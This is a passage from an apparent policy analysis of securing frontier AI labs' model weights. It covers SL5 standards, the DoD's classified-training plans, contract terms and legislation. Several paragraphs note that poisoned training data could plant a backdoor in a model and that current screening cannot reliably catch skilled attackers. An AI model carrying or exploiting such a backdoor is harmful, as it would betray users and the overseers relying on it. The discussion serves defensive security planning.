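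The other effort is a NIST draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They look for threats that guidance may not cover and suggest possible solutions. NIST released this first public draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until September 25.

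The NIST draft covers only the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the machines, how the machines run AI models, and where they store data. It leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. These are among the areas that need the most preparation for SL5. The draft is a basis for future guidelines and is voluntary for private companies. It could matter more to defense suppliers if the DoD draws on it for the Section 1513 framework.

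Improving an ordinary data center step by step may not be enough to reach SL5. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reports that, in a design exercise, adding controls to a general-purpose data center had "limited upside". The slides describe a special-purpose alternative that works more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what comes in. Comer and Young also concluded that a design could balance security and ease of use.

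SL3 is still useful because criminals and disloyal employees are real threats, and a lab can protect itself from them much sooner. But if Comer and Young are right, a lab that expects to need SL5 should start planning a new facility while it improves its current one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

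### The DoD's plan to train models on classified data

In March 2026, news reports described a DoD plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, in data centers accredited for classified work. Unlike the DoD's usual approach, this training would change the models' weights.

Once the fictional lab's training cluster had produced the base model, the lab would send a copy to the accredited data center, where cleared staff would train it further on classified documents. The new weights would have to stay in a classified environment, while the originals would remain in the training cluster, with whatever security they had before.

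| | Draft SL5 standard | Classified training plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it mainly protects | Base models, research methods and data | Classified data, and models trained on it |
| When the protection starts | During development | After the lab delivers a copy |
| Who approves the facility | The lab | The government |
| Effect on the original training cluster | The cluster moves into a weight enclave | None required |

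No one has publicly confirmed that such training has begun. The DoD's May announcement about its classified networks did not describe a training program, but the DoD could start one without announcing it.

Even if the program is under way, it doesn't require better security where labs make their base models. It could have some indirect effects. To train a model in the accredited data center, a lab might have to bring in its training software and some of its best methods. These would be better protected there, but copies would remain in the ordinary research environment. The lab's engineers might also learn to train models efficiently on isolated machines, which would be useful if the lab later adopted SL5.

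The effect would be much greater if a lab trained a base model from scratch in an accredited data center. The reported plan was for military versions of models, so it doesn't appear to include that.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the DoD, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies to secure the most advanced models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A lab could use that help to protect its base model and main training cluster, but the partnerships are voluntary.

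### Objections and open questions

Many researchers would object that SL5 would slow them down. The task force doesn't dispute that some of its requirements differ greatly from how labs work now. Its main answer is that labs should prepare for SL5 without switching to it yet. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Until then, researchers could keep their usual tools, although the lab would already be paying for buildings and chips it might never need.

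MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists work with the task force on building air gaps and measuring their effect on researchers' productivity. The task force is also building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. Results from these projects would be more useful than the current guesses about how much speed is lost.

A skeptic could also question whether the threat justifies the expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a capable intelligence service would try to keep a theft secret, and a lab that discovered one might not announce it.

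Preparing for SL5 might take too long. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the project by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, labs will likely automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. The task force therefore started with the slowest measures. A lab that waits until its models can do most AI research before ordering secure chips or constructing a building will be too late to protect those models during development.

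The task force is less confident about vetting, because private companies can use only legally permitted sources, which may not be enough to find people working for a foreign intelligence service. It suggests that labs may need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Defense work could help a lab here if the government agreed to vet the people who protect the weights as well as those who handle government secrets. The June memorandum lists help with vetting as one form the partnerships could take.

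Government vetting could create a new problem for foreign researchers. The task force has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring privacy laws allow in states such as California and Illinois. Just Security cites a report that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but left the ban out of a June executive order after the industry objected. If the ban had become a condition of government help, a lab might have had to choose between better vetting and keeping many of its researchers.

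Even an air-gapped lab has to bring in training data, software and research from outside, and an attacker can hide something harmful in them. A poisoned dataset could give a model a backdoor without anyone breaking into the network. The task force requires labs to isolate and screen everything they bring in, but admits that the best current methods can't reliably detect attacks by skilled adversaries.

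It recommends investing in better detection and recording which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so that the lab can rescan old data when the software improves. But the lab may already have trained a model on data that the new scan flags, and deleting that data would not remove its effects from the model's weights.

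## What contract terms could carry security beyond the enclave?

Several proposals would help the DoD use its agreements with labs to improve security at the training cluster. Paying a lab for specific improvements after an outside team has tested them seems the most dependable. A requirement covering every system used to make a model would reach further, but it could not cite a security standard for training clusters because none is finished. Requiring labs to report theft would cost little and cover the whole company, but a lab could comply without making its weights any safer.

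| Contract design | Systems it reaches | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement that follows the weights | Every system that created or changed the delivered model | The lab, unless it can raise its price | For now, probably the lab itself |
| Security as a factor in choosing suppliers | Whatever bidders describe | All bidders, including the losers | The officials who compare bids |
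| Payment for audited milestones | The systems the agreement names | The DoD | An outside assessor or a government team |
| Reporting of weight theft | Any system that holds weights | The lab | Usually nobody, unless the theft comes to light another way |
| Government-funded security research | None until a lab adopts the results | Taxpayers | Funding agencies, which check the research and not the labs |

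### Requirements that follow the weights

Such a requirement starts with the file that the lab delivers to the enclave. The lab traces the model's earlier versions and lists every system that created or changed them. It then has to secure those systems to a set standard. The broad reading of Section 1513 would allow this clause.

The difficulty is finding a suitable security standard for a contract to require. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models, and finds that none of the most common ones was designed for this. For example, companies usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it, in volumes that ordinary tools may not be able to inspect.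 Existing standards also don't do enough to protect the versions of a model that a lab saves during training.

A lab could meet an ordinary standard by putting a well-documented firewall around its data center, even if hundreds of researchers could still open the saved versions of the model. It could also do only the last stage of training on a small, secure machine and tell assessors that it had developed the DoD's version there. To prevent this, the clause would have to explicitly cover the original training. If the DoD built the clause on CMMC, the lab might also assess its own compliance, since the Department of War (2026) currently lets programs ask for self-assessments.

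The Foundation for American Innovation would adapt NIST's strictest set of controls, the one for high-impact systems, to AI training clusters. Security specialists would record where a cluster can't apply a control as written and specify a substitute. Until that work is done, the foundation recommends strict controls on the storage for saved versions of models and on the network that administrators use to manage the machines. The foundation asks little of procurement directly, but the DoD could cite the adapted standard in a contract. The foundation also warns that buyers have limited leverage over the few companies that make the main AI hardware.

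The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives procurement a larger role. It wants NIST to write a new standard with the DoD, other agencies and industry, in phases that begin with today's best practices and end with protection against advanced states. Governments could then require suppliers to meet it. A contract that cited only the first phase would require nothing new of a well-run lab. But delaying the requirement until the last phase might be too late, since IAPS points out that adding security to a finished data center is harder and more expensive than designing it in.

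### Security as a factor in choosing suppliers

The DoD could instead score bidders on how well they protect their development systems. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, treats the government's cybersecurity rules for suppliers as a blueprint for AI. It lists balancing trust and verification as one of the difficulties. That would be a serious problem here, because officials would be comparing the labs' own descriptions of systems that few outsiders have seen.

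Suppose the DoD gives up to 70 points for a model's performance, 20 for price and 10 for security. A careful lab scores 9 for security and a careless one 4. If their prices are equal, the careless lab still wins if its model earns six more points for performance. A security minimum that every bidder had to meet would prevent this. Even then, a lab could win with a convincing plan to secure its training cluster and never carry it out, unless the DoD wrote the plan into the agreement.

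Security scores also matter only if a poor one can keep a lab from winning a contract. In May 2026, the DoD made agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If it wants every leading model it can get, a poor score may have no consequences for a lab.

### Payment for audited milestones

Many OTAs already pay by milestone. The DoD could add milestones for security work outside the enclave, such as moving all saved versions of a model into guarded storage, and pay only after an outside team has tested the result. A mostly commercial lab can recover little of the cost of company-wide security under ordinary contracts, so these payments would give it a financial reason to do the work.

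The DoD might struggle to set a fair price for the security work. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the law exempts nontraditional contractors from some requirements on cost data and cost accounting, although the DoD can waive the exemption. If a lab qualified, officials might not see what the work cost. They might also pay for improvements the lab was going to make anyway.

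A lab that wanted the money without the disruption would propose milestones it could meet by writing documents, such as a security plan. Or it could harden the cluster that trained its last model and train the next one somewhere else. The agreement should therefore apply to whichever cluster trains the models the DoD will receive. The DoD could also hold back part of the payment until a second test a year later, in case the lab relaxed its controls after the first.

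### Reporting thefts anywhere in the company

S.4656 would make labs report the theft of weights from any of their systems. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand put forward another bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would also require regular reports when nothing has gone wrong. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the DoD about their security practices and who has access to their model weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

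To certify such a list, a lab would first have to find out who can reach its weights. If the fictional lab found 900 names, it might remove some. But the bill would not require it to, and the security guidance the DoD would issue under the bill would be voluntary. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the annual defense bill, the DoD would likewise recommend vetting, access controls and monitoring for labs' training infrastructure, but no contractor would have to adopt them.

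A lab could therefore comply by accurately describing a badly secured cluster. It might also avoid the duty by keeping its deals below $100 million or by selling through another company's platform, depending on how the final rules count such sales.

IAPS also recommends using federal procurement rules to require incident reports. It gives the example of OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. A government agency might have been better able to judge this. Agencies could also use one lab's report to warn the others.

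### Government-funded research and the SL5 sprint

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published a plan for the government to develop the technology that labs would need for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that labs underinvest in security for two reasons. First, they suffer only a fraction of the harm from an attack. For instance, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war doesn't reduce the lab's profits in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't.

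The sprint would take two to three years. DARPA, the DoD's advanced research agency, would fund methods for making existing software safer. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund secure chips or develop them with industry. Civilian and defense security agencies would design better screening for lab staff. Teams led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an employee's credentials. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These exercises could test a training cluster far more severely than a compliance assessment does.

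Under the plan for buildings, the DoD or the Department of Energy would first support small pilot facilities that run finished models but do no pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The pilots would host government work and could take in a model that turned out, after training, to need strong protection. Like a defense enclave, they would not secure the cluster where the lab trains its models. Later, the government would own full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

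Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 but leaves open whether the government should later require labs to adopt it, reward them for adopting it, or let them choose. A lab could therefore take part in every research project without changing its training cluster. The DoD could reduce that risk by making adoption of a finished tool a paid milestone.

IAPS proposes a smaller program that could probably start sooner. DARPA would appoint two new program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. The government would consider funding the work through OTAs, small business grants and prizes. Public money makes particular sense for hardware because a single lab's contract is unlikely to persuade a chipmaker to redesign its products.

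### Two designs in the fictional lab

Suppose the fictional lab has a two-year agreement worth $100 million a year. In one version, the lab must secure every system that created or changed the model it delivers. In the other, the DoD adds three payments of $10 million each for work outside the enclave:

- The lab finds every copy of the weights and deletes those it doesn't need.
- It moves the remaining development copies into guarded storage, and researchers work with them through tools that don't expose the files.
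- An outside team spends a month trying to steal a dummy weight file from each zone that normally holds weights, and the lab fixes the weaknesses it finds.

| Zone | Requirement that follows the weights | Audited milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Office systems | Little change, except to login services that protect the cluster | The lab deletes stray copies from laptops |
| Research environment | The standard applies wherever researchers train the model further | Researchers lose direct access to the weight files |
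| Training cluster | The standard applies in full | Guarded storage, an outside test and repairs |
| Commercial serving | No change | An outside test and repairs |
| Defense enclave | No further change | An outside test and repairs |

The requirement doesn't cover the commercial servers because they receive the model after training and aren't used to make the DoD's copy. It would therefore help more against tampering than against theft. In the earlier example, spies had a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from the commercial environment. If five of those percentage points came from the commercial servers, the requirement wouldn't reduce that part of the risk, however well the lab secured the other zones. A clause could instead cover every copy of the weights, but it would be harder to describe as narrowly tailored to the DoD's needs, as Section 1513 calls for.

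The milestones cover more zones but do less in some of them. None of the three would stop an attacker from altering the training data, so the DoD would need a fourth if it were worried about backdoors.

### The case for leaving requirements at the enclave

An official who wants good models in service quickly has sound reasons to require security only for the enclave. The enclave already protects the DoD's own secrets, and reviewing the training cluster could take months, during which soldiers would be using an older model. The DoD's leaders also clearly favor speed. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that the department's AI strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board to deal with whatever slows AI down.

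Stricter terms could also reduce the number of bidders. GovCIO's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* says compliance costs often deter technology firms from government work, and Congress has been trying to lower those costs. A startup that trains its models in a rented data center might not be able to change the building's security at any price.

Such terms could also extend the government's reach into private research, since auditors in the research environment could see methods that a lab hasn't published. Under S.4656 (U.S. Senate, 2026), the secretary would pass each incident report to six named recipients, including Cyber Command, and to any others the secretary chose. The bill calls for procedures to protect trade secrets, but every extra copy of a report on how someone broke in adds to the risk of a leak. Labs also have a recent reason to distrust the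 DoD, since a court found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for the company's criticism.

The DoD may not have enough leverage to require company-wide security. Its contract pays the fictional lab $100 million a year, little more than 1% of the lab's income. The enclave costs $29 million a year and a company-wide upgrade $80 million, so a contract that required both would lose money even before the lab's other expenses. The lab could more easily accept a requirement limited to the systems its 1,000 researchers use. That would cost $35 million a year, counting $10,000 per researcher for tools and 5% of their working time, and would leave $36 million a year for the rest of the work.

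Industry would probably resist even that. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, released a broad contract clause on AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that after substantial pushback, the agency narrowed the clause to focus on large language models that process government data. That scope is close to the enclave boundary in existing defense rules.

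These arguments are strong against a company-wide requirement but weaker against paid milestones. The DoD could start using a model on the first day while the lab worked towards the milestones, and a startup could decline the milestones and still bid. Securing only the enclave would also leave the DoD exposed to models being tampered with before delivery.

### Would general regulation work better?

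Tillipman argues that procurement is a poor substitute for public law. She writes about how the military may use AI, but much of her argument also applies to security. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they settle its terms without public debate. Under an OTA, even the procedure for resolving disputes depends on what they negotiated. If a lab delivers its model through another company's platform, its obligations may be spread over several contracts. Enforcement also usually comes after a breach, which is particularly unhelpful when weights are stolen, because the DoD can stop paying the lab but can't get the copy back.

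Tillipman's argument is less damaging to security terms in one respect, because it shows how little a company can do if the government breaks its promises about use. With security terms, the government would be enforcing the company's promises and would control the money. It would still need a credible threat to switch suppliers. Tillipman cites a report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration was ready to force Anthropic to keep supplying it until a replacement was available. The DoD's later switch to other models makes the threat more credible, at least when rivals offer something similar.

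A general law would apply to labs regardless of who their customers were. When the DoD removed Anthropic's models, any security terms in their agreement would have lost much of their effect, even though the weights were just as attractive to spies. A law would also impose similar costs on all the leading US labs, which would ease the competitive problem that Nevo describes. A law is therefore better than contract terms for basic protection against theft, especially since much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people with no connection to the DoD.

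But a law would need the same unfinished standard and might not pass. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, which is different from making them secure the weights. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus are Republicans, despite the White House's steady opposition to regulating AI.

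In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's new AI framework a de facto licensing system for models. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. Such a system could apply to labs that don't sell to the DoD, but until the government publishes it, the public can't judge it any better than a redacted contract.

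The government could also develop advanced AI itself. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House (2026) would have the DoD study a central, highly secure project that it would lead. The project would put the training cluster inside a defense facility from the start, but only for the government's models.

Contracts would still be useful even if Congress passed a general law. The DoD could use them to buy protection that matters more to the military than to other customers, such as extra checks for backdoors while a lab trains the next model it will deliver.
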